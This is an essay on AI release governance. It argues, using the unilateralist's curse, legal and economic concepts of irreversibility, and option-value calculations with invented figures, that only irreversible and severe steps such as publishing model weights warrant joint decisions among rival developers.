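# Which frontier AI actions are irreversible enough to require joint decisions

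## Why should rival AI developers ever decide a step together?

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. These companies compete, and each normally decides alone when to release a model and on what terms. For most releases, there is little reason to change this. A few steps, however, change the situation of every other developer and of the public once a single company has taken them. There is an argument for making those steps joint decisions, which several developers must reach together before any of them acts.

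### Weights and the three forms of access

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model, so the terms of a release depend largely on who gets a copy.

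Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues explain that this control lets the developer gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. Under gated release, the developer gives copies of the weights to approved recipients, who run the model on their own machines. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", although most come without the training data or pipeline. These three forms are points on a longer spectrum, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight*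 (2026) describes as running from models that a company keeps for internal use to full publication of weights, data and code.

Open weights have large benefits. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, that some research on the inner workings of models needs direct access to the weights, and that an organisation with sensitive data can run the model on its own premises. Smaller communities can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect. But releasing the weights is irreversible, while a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later.

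Well-informed developers with much the same evidence disagree about whether publishing a powerful model would do more good than harm, and in July 2026 they did so in public. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, presented open-source software as the precedent for open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month in a post published by Anthropic. He agreed with much of the letter and opposed any ban on open-weight models, but he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he feared that in biology it would help attackers more.

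### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that ordinary disagreement of this kind is enough to produce too many harmful actions. It considers situations in which any one of several parties can, alone, take a step that affects all the others. It assumes that the step has a true value, *V*, which counts the good and harm to everyone and is the same whoever takes the step. No party knows *V*. Each party's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Each party wants only the common good, and acts if its estimate is above zero.

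Suppose the step is harmful, so that *V* is negative. A party misjudges it when its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. If *F* gives the probability that an error falls below a given size, this happens with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The harmful step stays untaken only if every one of the *N* parties judges correctly, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability that somebody takes it is therefore

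*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose five developers each hold a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging publication as safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one publishes. With two developers that chance would be 36%, and with ten it would be 89%. The risk rises with the number of developers, even if each is just as careful, because there are more chances for someone to be wrong.

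The group almost never makes the opposite mistake of withholding something beneficial. If publication would do good, and each developer wrongly judges it harmful with the same probability of 0.2, the public loses the benefit only if all five are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or roughly one in three thousand. Although each developer errs equally often in both directions, the group's errors are nearly always towards release.

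Rival developers can take a harmful step even when all of them mean well. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic estimate of the step's value decides whether it is taken. As a group grows, the average of its independent estimates tends to approach the truth, while the highest estimate tends to move further above it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overvalued the item most. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who in 1859 had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

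Self-interest adds a separate problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the usual case for racing, which it rejects, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the same worry between firms, where each may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Assurance about what rivals are doing would ease that worry but not the unilateralist's curse, which arises even among parties who trust each other completely but disagree. The two problems probably make each other worse, since a company that stands to profit from a release has a motive to believe it is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI development, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome.

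Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a party in this position should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. Parties can do this by pooling their evidence, lowering their own estimates, or deferring to a group procedure such as a majority vote. In the five-developer example, a majority would wrongly approve the release only if three or more misjudged it, which has a probability of about 6%.

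### Where reversibility enters

These figures count mistakes but don't measure the harm they cause. Suppose the optimistic developer in the example offers its model through hosted access. Misuse appears, the developer sees that its rivals were right, and it shuts the service down, so the harm is limited to what happened before the shutdown. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse still applies, in a milder form, when an action can be undone. People waste effort on undoing the error, damage may occur before anyone notices it, and parties who disagree may keep doing and undoing the same thing.

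Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. If it later regrets the decision, it can't switch the model off, because other people have copies. One developer's mistake is enough to make a model of that kind available to everyone, however long the other four keep their own models closed.

As an invented example, suppose a mistaken release causes 100 units of harm if it is permanent and 5 units if the developer soon withdraws it. If the probability of a mistake is 67% in both cases, the expected harm is 67 units in the first and a little over 3 in the second. The curse therefore does much more harm when an action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can reverse its important effects within a stated time at acceptable cost.

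The difference grows over time because a decision to keep weights closed has to hold every time someone reconsiders it, while a single decision to publish is enough to release them. If the five developers reconsidered the question a year later, with new and independent errors, the probability that at least one had published by then would rise from 67% to 89%.

### Objections to the argument

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not obviously support their argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the American war in Vietnam. Most of the officials with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept silent if he had imagined a vote among them. In an earlier version of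 the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas use Galileo as the example and call the implication embarrassing for their argument.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that people acting alone have sometimes done good. People may remember successful mavericks more easily than failed ones. In the past, deference to authority may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse brought it closer to the right level. A vote could also include people who are unable to act themselves, and the American public might well have voted for Ellsberg's leak.

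A harsher critic could reply that people who act against their group still risk lawsuits, lost funding and lost friends, and that a general rule of conformity would discourage them further. This seems right as an argument against applying the principle to every field of life. It has less force against applying it to frontier developers, who tend to gain users and goodwill by releasing a strong model. Irreversibility alone does not answer the critic, since Ellsberg could not have taken his leak back either. The worst outcome also matters, because the harm from a mistaken leak of old war documents is limited, while the harm from misuse of a sufficiently capable model in biology might not be.

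Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics of the curse but questioned how often it matters. He argued that institutions already catch many individual errors. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is designed to find them. Markets also need entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. He expected the curse to matter most where there is a small chance of an extreme loss, where regulation is weak, and where the technology is new. He thought all three would apply to future AI, though not to the AI of 2016. He also judged the risk from a new technology to be low if regulators or the manufacturer can quickly control any problem. That is often possible with hosted models but not with published weights, so his reply supports a narrow version of the argument he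 meant to limit.

Another objection concerns how the model assumes parties reason. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong essay, notes that a party's choice matters only if nobody else has acted. In that case, the others probably judged the step harmful, which gives the party a reason to doubt its own favourable impression. But if every party reasoned this way and always held back, their inaction would be no evidence of their judgements, and each party would have only its own judgement to rely on. In the stable outcome that the essay derives, parties with a favourable impression act only some of the time.

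If fifteen parties are each right 75% of the time and count both kinds of mistake as equally bad, a party with a favourable impression should act in about 15% of cases. By the essay's formulas, a harmful step then goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if the parties simply follow their first impressions and less than 2% if they decide by majority vote. Careful reasoning therefore more than halves the risk, but the parties can remove the rest only by talking to each other. It is unknown whether AI companies reason this carefully. The essay cites research on federal auctions in which firms did allow for the winner's curse, but bidders lose their own money when they get it wrong, while most of the harm from a mistaken release would fall on other people.

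The assumption of independent errors is weaker still. Frontier developers probably share many of their tests and habits of thought. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistaken release in the example would be 20% rather than 67%, and a vote would not help, since all five would vote the same wrong way. The actual figure must lie somewhere between, but nobody has measured where. The 67% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

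### What a joint decision costs

A rule that lets any one party block a step reverses the unilateralist's curse and tends to block beneficial steps too often. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Research on committees has generally found unanimity a poor way to pool what members know, although *A rationale for unanimity in committees* identifies an exception: when members gain or lose personally by how they vote, unanimity can encourage them to speak truthfully. If five developers needed unanimous consent, and each independently had a 0.2 probability of misjudging a beneficial release as harmful, at least one would block it 67% of the time. A majority vote would wrongly block it about 6% of the time, and would wrongly approve a harmful release equally often if developers misjudged those at the same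 rate. Wrongly blocking a release is the less serious error, because the developer can propose it again with better evidence.

The main harm from a wrong refusal is then delay. Delaying an open-weight model hurts the researchers, small firms and network defenders who would have used it in the meantime. Even a correct approval takes time and requires a company to tell its rivals about an unreleased product.

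Joint decisions also reduce competition. Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013 that their principle could strengthen groups that are already powerful, giving the example of mafia bosses whose cartel lasts longer if each defers to the rest. A few leading companies with a say over each other's releases could easily start using it to protect their own position. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics already make this objection to government measures to slow AI development. A vote among developers also leaves out nearly everyone the release would affect.

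Companies might not keep to a joint procedure for minor matters. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI, under a shared risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, can sustain mutual restraint when it is intermediate, and no longer profit from racing when it is high. This analysis covers the speed of development, which a firm can change at any time, not the release of an AI system. Still, it suggests that rivals will voluntarily bind themselves only when they see a large danger to themselves.

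The list of joint decisions should be short, as an example in the same invented units as before illustrates. Suppose one proposed release in ten is harmful. A majority vote lowers the chance that a harmful release goes ahead from 67% to 6%. This prevents about 6 units of harm per proposal where releases are permanent, and about 0.3 where developers can withdraw them. If each vote causes 1 unit of harm through delay and lost competition, voting is worthwhile only for permanent releases. A developer may update a hosted model many times a year, and voting would cause that harm every time.

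## What does it mean for an action to be irreversible?

Joint decisions are worthwhile mainly for steps that developers cannot take back, so a rule that relies on joint decisions needs a way to recognise such steps. Under the definition given earlier, an action is irreversible if nobody can reverse its important effects within a stated time at acceptable cost. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as reversing, which effects are important, how much time and money is too much, and whose efforts count. Much of the careful thinking about these choices comes from environmental economics, law and ethics, which considered steps such as felling forests and damming rivers.

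### Four meanings of "undo"

Suppose a company learns that a medicine it sells damages some patients' kidneys. It can stop selling the medicine and recall the bottles already in pharmacies and homes. Doctors can try to restore the patients' kidneys, and the company can compensate those who don't recover. People might describe any of these steps as undoing the damage, but one can succeed without the others. The company could stop sales in an afternoon while thousands of bottles remain in use, or collect every bottle while some patients still need dialysis.

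Recall, for an AI system, means ending everyone's ability to use something already released. It prevents further harm, while repair deals with harm already done. In the earlier invented example, a mistaken release caused 100 units of harm if it was permanent and 5 if the developer soon withdrew it. Those figures would fit a model whose misuse causes 2 units of harm a month and lasts fifty months if the release is permanent, or two and a half months if the developer withdraws it. If half the harm could be repaired, the totals would fall to 50 and 2.5. Recall therefore reduces harm much more than repair does when harm builds up steadily. If a single user causes all 100 units in the first week, recall comes too late and only repair can help.

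The main effect of an action depends on the kind of action. When a developer releases a model, the main effect is usually that other people gain a new capability, which recalling the model would reverse. When someone destroys a database, the main effect is the destruction itself, which only repair would reverse.

Compensation is different because it can leave the loss as it was. American courts meet this problem when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until the court has decided the case. The plaintiff must show that "irreparable harm" is likely without the order. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) describes a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever people can do is not enough. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that money can seldom make up for environmental injury,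 but Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that the Court did not explain why.

Sunstein's essay distinguishes two conceptions of irreversibility. One concerns lost flexibility, and the other concerns the loss of goods that differ in kind from anything that could replace them. People would pay only a limited amount to save a species of tiger, but they do not value it in the way they value money. This is a good reason not to count compensation as reversal. If compensation counted, a company with enough money could reverse almost any harm.

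### Is every action irreversible?

The word "irreversible" doesn't help in choosing which steps need special care if it applies to every action or to none. Every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because nobody can change the past. Sunstein gives the example of someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get those hours back. Pols and Romijn (2017) observe in *Evaluating irreversible social harms* that there is also a sense in which no change is irreversible, since people could in principle undo its effects with enough time, energy and resources.

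Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, reply that decisions differ in whether people can later make up for their consequences. A manufacturer that produces too much one month can sell the surplus and produce less the next, with hardly any loss, but it cannot easily get its money back if it builds too large a factory.

Their main example is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which could supply heat for generating electricity. If the government preserves the geysers, a later government can change the law and build power stations. If it builds the power stations, they will eventually lower the underground pressure until the geysers stop, and no later law could restart them. Time passes irreversibly in both cases, but only building the power stations takes a choice away from later generations.

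In other early economic work, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) also treated a decision as irreversible if it significantly reduced future choices, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In the same year, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of clear-cutting a redwood forest, which would permanently end the benefits of preserving it. This work led to the idea of quasi-option value, the gain from being able to use later information.

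Losing an option matters only if the option was valuable. A couple who spend July in Greece can no longer spend that July in Norway, but they can go to Norway the following year. Fisher and Krutilla accept that an oversized factory is an irreversible mistake for its owner, but they regard most such mistakes as negligible for the economy as a whole.

Pols and Romijn also treat a reduction in people's options as a loss of welfare. This is difficult to apply to publishing a model's weights, which greatly increases what other people can do but removes the option of keeping the model out of circulation. They note that more options are not always better, especially when some of them make large-scale destruction possible. Deciding whether a release is a loss therefore requires judging how much the lost option was worth, as well as counting options.

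### Degrees of irreversibility

Few actions are completely reversible or completely irreversible. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at its end. An action's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether anything can replace what people lost.

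The last of these depends on whether people value a thing for what it does or for being that particular thing. Pols and Romijn use the example of a broken pair of escargot tongs. A new pair does the same job, so the owner has lost little. A replica of a sacred grove or an ancestral grave would not satisfy the community that had lost the original.

In *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint on AI governance, Duseja (2026) applies the functional test, calling harm "effectively irreversible" when restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within "governance-relevant time horizons". On this view, a remedy need not give victims back exactly what they had, but it doesn't count if it comes too late to help.

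The time limit matters because nature and technology can eventually restore a great deal. Fisher and Krutilla describe forests that would take centuries to regain their original mix of species after clear-cutting. Their example of a dam also shows that stopping an action may not restore what was there before. Engineers can dismantle a dam, but the reservoir will have filled with sediment and its banks may have slipped, so a different landscape will grow there. For AI, the time limit should be shorter than the time in which serious harm would occur, because a remedy that takes three years is little use against harm that takes three months.

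Fisher and Krutilla argue that if restoration is excessively expensive or slow, society should be as careful as if it were impossible. Restoration may also fail, so the definition should also include the probability of success.

Whether a change can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. Pols and Romijn argue that a change is always reversible or irreversible *for* somebody. A village may be unable to restore eroded farmland that a national government could restore. The answer can also change with people's circumstances, since a community that has just lost much of its income can no longer afford repairs it could have paid for the year before.

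These conditions fit into one expression. Let *q*(*T*, *C*) be the highest probability that any party, spending at most *C*, can restore the functional equivalent of what the action changed within time *T*. The action is irreversible if

*q*(*T*, *C*) < *q*\*,

where *q*\* is the lowest chance of success that people are prepared to accept. Suppose that a clean-up of a polluted lake has a 30% chance of success with $10 million and one year, and a 90% chance with $200 million and ten years. If people require an 80% chance, the pollution is irreversible on the smaller budget and reversible on the larger one.

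People may also be unwilling to reverse an action even when they can. Sunstein recounts a 1989 case about an American law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have only started. An agency that studies the effects too late may therefore be unwilling to stop, even if it still could. A company that has built its business around a product may be similarly reluctant to withdraw it, so a realistic estimate of *q* should account for willingness as well as ability.

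Facts alone cannot determine *T*, *C* and *q*\*. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and considers whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. A systematic review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025), found that environmental researchers use the word with normative as well as descriptive meanings. Two AI developers could therefore agree about every likely effect of a release and still disagree about whether it is irreversible. They would need to agree on a time, a cost and a probability before a particular case came up, because each would later have a reason to choose numbers that suited its own product.

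### Holding back can also be irreversible

Caution can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein notes that if a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets that oil when they otherwise would have. Efforts to cut fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which could cause a different kind of irreversible harm. Some American appeals courts used to presume that environmental violations caused irreparable harm, but they made an exception where an injunction would cause such harm too. For example, an order against using a logging road could keep crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. Sunstein concludes that decision-makers have to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on all sides.

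A developer that keeps a medical AI model closed for a year can still publish it afterwards, but this will not help patients who died in the meantime. Critics of delay are right to call that loss irreversible. But the developer can end the delay whenever the evidence changes, which limits the loss.

A withheld model can still be published later, but this advantage disappears if the opportunity passes. A model that could help contain an epidemic may be of little use once the epidemic is over. In such a case, withholding and publishing each remove a valuable choice, so the permanence of publication is no longer enough to decide between them.

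Sunstein points out that individuals and societies sometimes pay to give up flexibility. Ulysses gave it up when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Publishing a model's weights is a similar commitment to users. A hospital that builds its software on them knows that the developer can't later withdraw the model or raise its price. Irreversible changes can also be beneficial, and Pols and Romijn give education as an example.

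### Three small cases

Suppose a developer deletes every copy of an old model's weights. If the developer still has the training data and code, it can train a replacement, but training usually involves random choices, so the new model would probably behave a little differently. The deletion is reversible in the sense that another training run can restore similar function, but nobody can recover exactly the same model. If the data or code is gone too, even a close equivalent may be impossible to train. Researchers could no longer repeat experiments on the original model, and users who preferred it would have to use another.

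Deleting a model nevertheless poses little danger to anyone else. It gives outsiders no new capability, and rival developers can carry on as before. The unilateralist's curse doesn't arise either, because only someone who holds the weights can delete them. If several organisations held copies, the model would be lost only if all of them deleted it, so one mistaken party could not cause the loss alone. Deletion could do wider harm if investigators needed the model as evidence after an accident, but a duty to preserve evidence would deal with that without requiring rivals to decide jointly.

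A change to a chatbot's tone is much easier to reverse. If an update makes a hosted chatbot too flattering and users complain, the developer can restore the previous version within days, at low cost and with near certainty. Some effects may remain, since a user might have left a good job on the flattering version's advice. Any change that reaches millions of people will leave a few effects that nobody can reverse, so the definition covers only the important ones. If the update had led large numbers of people into dangerous decisions, restoring the old version would not be enough.

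Disclosing a secret is irreversible at once. If an employee posts a company's secret method on a public forum, the company can have the post removed, but people who have read it still know the method. A warning therefore has to come before the disclosure. Logging a forest is different because loggers who are warned partway through can still stop and save the rest.

Telling a secret to only a few people limits its spread but doesn't reverse the disclosure, because the company can't make them forget it. If ten people learn the secret and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

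### Severity is a separate condition

Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not call for special precautions. Permanently deleting a file of old meeting notes is also irreversible, but few people would care. Conversely, a mistake that stopped a country's pension payments for a month would be severe even if the government later paid everyone in full.

Jeff Bezos popularised a simpler distinction in Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015. He compared reversible decisions to two-way doors, which people can walk back through, and said they should be made quickly, while one-way doors call for slow deliberation and wide consultation. He also warned that large companies tend to use the slow process for decisions that don't need it, which is a good argument against requiring joint procedures for ordinary product updates. But his one-way doors are consequential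 decisions that are irreversible or nearly so, so the distinction doesn't cover permanent steps that hardly matter or reversible ones that could do great damage in a short time.

Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) applies different principles to irreversible and catastrophic harm. Regulators should pay to keep their options open when harm is irreversible, and take special precautions against the worst case when it is catastrophic. The two do overlap, since a death is both permanent and grave, and Sunstein was tempted to treat irreversibility as part of seriousness, something that makes a harm worse. Duseja also separates permanence from scale. For irreversible harm that stays local, he proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. For irreversible harm that spreads through society, he proposes preventive design requirements.

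The earlier voting example shows why both conditions matter. With the figures used there, a majority vote is worth holding only if a harmful release would cause more than about 16 units of harm.

A permanent step that would cause other people 2 units of harm falls well short of that threshold. A hosted service that could cause 40 units of harm before anyone withdrew it would exceed the threshold, even though the service is reversible. Its developer may have a less burdensome remedy than a vote, however, because it can open the service to a few hundred people first and shut it down if they begin to misuse it.

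## How much is it worth to wait before a step that cannot be undone?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up quasi-option value, the gain from being able to use later information. A small example shows when that gain outweighs the losses from delay.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer must choose between publishing a model's weights now and waiting a year. Publishing now gives people benefits worth 10 units during that year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model turns out to be good and brings further benefits of 40, and a 20% chance that it turns out to be harmful and causes a loss of 100. These numbers are invented, and they include the benefits and harms to everyone.

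| | Good (0.8) | Harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 22 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 40 | −100 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if good | 40 | 0 | 32 |

If the developer will know by next year whether the model is harmful, waiting is worth 32, compared with 22 for publishing now and nothing for never publishing. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation would lead to publishing now because it compares only the last two options and omits waiting, shown in the third row.

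Quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting, which here is 32 − 12 = 20. This equals the expected harm that the developer avoids, 0.2 × 100. Waiting loses 10 in early benefits, so the developer is still 10 units better off by waiting.

Publishing now becomes the better choice if the developer can recall a harmful model after a loss of only 5. It is then worth 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 5 = 41, while waiting is still worth 32. Publishing now is better as long as the loss before recall stays below 50, but recall also has to be fairly reliable. If it works with probability *r* and otherwise the full loss of 100 follows, publishing now is worth 22 + 19*r*, which exceeds 32 only when *r* is above about 53%.

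With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better only if the model has more than a 10% chance of proving harmful. Below that, the expected harm is smaller than the 10 units lost to a year's delay.

### The general formula

Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) gives a clear version of the model that Arrow, Fisher and Henry developed in 1974. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of wild land or develop it. Development is permanent. The planner knows the first-period benefits, but the second-period benefits depend on an unknown quantity, θ, such as the value of a species that lives there.

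Let *B*₁(0) be the first-period benefit of preserving the land. Let *B*₂(0, θ) and *B*₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefits if the land is then preserved or developed, and let E stand for the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. A planner who preserves the land at first and expects to learn θ before choosing again can expect

*V*(learning) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}].

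A planner who preserves the land at first but expects to learn nothing must choose by averages:

*V*(no learning) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}.

Quasi-option value is *V*(learning) − *V*(no learning). In the publication example, *B*₁(0) is zero because a withheld model gives the public no benefit. *V*(learning) is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 32, and *V*(no learning) is the larger of 0 and 12, which is 12, so the quasi-option value is 20.

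The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns θ can always ignore it and choose the action that is best on average. It is zero if no possible discovery would change the decision. For example, the developer would gain nothing by learning θ if even a bad outcome left the public better off with the model than without it. The planner maximises expected benefits, so these results don't depend on a dislike of risk.

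Fisher and Hanemann apply the formula to a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might help breeders produce a perennial crop. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing the habitat and only $0.8 billion from preserving it. The planner should still wait unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by at least $0.328 billion, the option value, because a planner who waits can develop later and still get the expected future benefits.

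*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) discusses using the same idea to find the tax on immediate development that would lead a planner who ignores future learning to make the right choice. In the publication example, the tax is 20, the expected loss in the cases where the developer would want to reverse its decision. It reduces the value of publishing now from 22 to 2, which is less than the 12 that a developer expecting to learn nothing would get by waiting.

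Estimates of the value of waiting in real decisions vary widely. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Quasi-option value, the value of delaying an irreversible choice in order to learn more, justified protecting more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. An AI developer therefore can't assume that the value of waiting will be large just because a step is permanent.

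### Two kinds of option value

Economists studying business investment reached a similar idea through finance. A firm that can delay building a factory is much like the holder of a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option. Economists call such opportunities "real options", and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made the approach widely known.

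Dixit and Pindyck define option value as the best a firm can do if it may wait and learn, minus the best it can do if it must invest now or never. In the publication example, these are 32 and 22, so the option value by their definition is 10 rather than 20.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two option values were the same, because postponing a decision is valuable only if the firm learns in the meantime, and learning is valuable only if the firm can still postpone. Mensink and Requate answered a later version of this argument in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what a firm gains or loses by acting later without learning anything. Here the pure postponement value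 is 12 − 22 = −10, and adding it to the quasi-option value of 20 gives a Dixit-Pindyck value of 10.

Fisher's reasoning about why waiting is valuable is sound, but Dixit and Pindyck's option value equals quasi-option value only in some cases. Fisher's calculation assumes that waiting is the best choice even if the developer expects to learn nothing. In the publication example, such a developer would publish at once, so the calculation leaves out what the developer would lose by delaying. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases. For Dixit and Pindyck's example of a widget factory, the same paper gives their option value as 173 and the quasi-option value as 227.

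Publishing now is right only if it is worth more than 32 units, the sum of the quasi-option value (20) and the value of keeping the chance to publish later without new information (12). *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows why the second value must be included. A developer that compared the 22 units from publishing now with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly conclude that it should publish. Equivalently, the developer can compare the quasi-option value of 20 with the 10 units of early benefits it would give up by waiting. The Dixit-Pindyck value is more useful for judging a joint procedure because it already subtracts the cost of delay. A procedure that makes it possible to wait and learn is worth having if it costs less than 10 units.

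### When learning requires acting

Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns does not depend on whether the land is developed. This is reasonable for their corn example, since researchers can study a wild plant without destroying its habitat. But some knowledge comes only from acting. A particle accelerator, for example, can't produce discoveries until someone builds it. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) concludes that for research facilities the effect is in principle the opposite of the one Arrow and Fisher found.

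Supporters of open-weight release can make a similar argument. Outside researchers find faults that a developer's own staff miss, and some uses appear only when many people have the model. If a developer would learn nothing by keeping the model closed, it should publish now, because publishing is worth 22 and waiting is worth 12.

A developer can also learn by taking a smaller step than publication. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, compares a limited pilot with immediate deployment and with waiting. A pilot costs less than full deployment, teaches the company things it could not learn by waiting, and lets it decide later whether to commit. Hosted access can serve as a pilot for publishing weights. Suppose a year of hosted access provides 4 of the 10 units of early benefit, reveals whether the model is harmful, and causes a loss of 5 if it is. Its expected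 value is 4 + 32 − 1 = 35, more than publishing now or waiting without any users.

Hosted access may not reveal some dangers, because people who hold the weights can alter the model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. If the pilot detects only a fraction *s* of harmful models, and the rest cause the full loss of 100 after publication, the pilot is worth 16 + 19*s*, which is still better than publishing immediately if *s* is above about 32%. The need to learn by acting is therefore a good reason not to keep a model entirely private, but a weaker reason to publish its weights at once.

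### When waiting has permanent costs

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. In the OECD guide's example of global warming, governments that delay cutting emissions avoid spending money they could not recover, but the planet continues to warm. When both acting and waiting cause irreversible losses, the prospect of better information doesn't by itself favour delay.

During an epidemic, the early benefits in the publication example might be 25 instead of 10. Publishing now would then be worth 37, compared with 32 for waiting, and the developer would be right to publish despite the 20% chance of harm, unless it could give doctors hosted access.

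The theory is less clear-cut when a step can be taken in different sizes. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, explains a theorem that Larry Epstein published in 1980. Let *J* be the most that a planner can expect from the second period after a first step of size *x*, given the planner's beliefs about the unknown quantity. The slope of *J* with respect to *x* measures how a slightly larger first step changes what the planner can achieve later. According to the theorem, if this slope is a concave function of the planner's beliefs, meaning that its graph bends downwards, the prospect of better information makes the best first step smaller. If the slope is convex, the same prospect makes the best first step larger, and if it is neither, the best first step may become larger or smaller.

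For a permanent step that is all or nothing, the prospect of better information never makes acting now more attractive. Publishing weights is close to this case, because a developer can hardly publish them partially. In a gated release, the developer can choose ten recipients or a thousand. Mäler also considers steps that people can reverse at a fixed cost per unit, where the prospect of learning sometimes leads to a larger first step because the cost of reversal limits how much the planner can lose. The economic argument for caution is therefore strongest for full publication and less certain for a small gated release, particularly if the developer could recover some of the copies.

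### Rivals who may release first

Waiting protects the public only if the model stays unavailable while the developer learns. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a rival publishes a close substitute during the year, before anyone knows whether such models are harmful. The public then gets the later benefits or harms whatever the developer decides, and their expected value is 12. Waiting is worth

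(1 − *q*) × 32 + *q* × 12 = 32 − 20*q*,

so publishing now becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds 0.5. How quickly rivals match a new model in practice is a matter for measurement.

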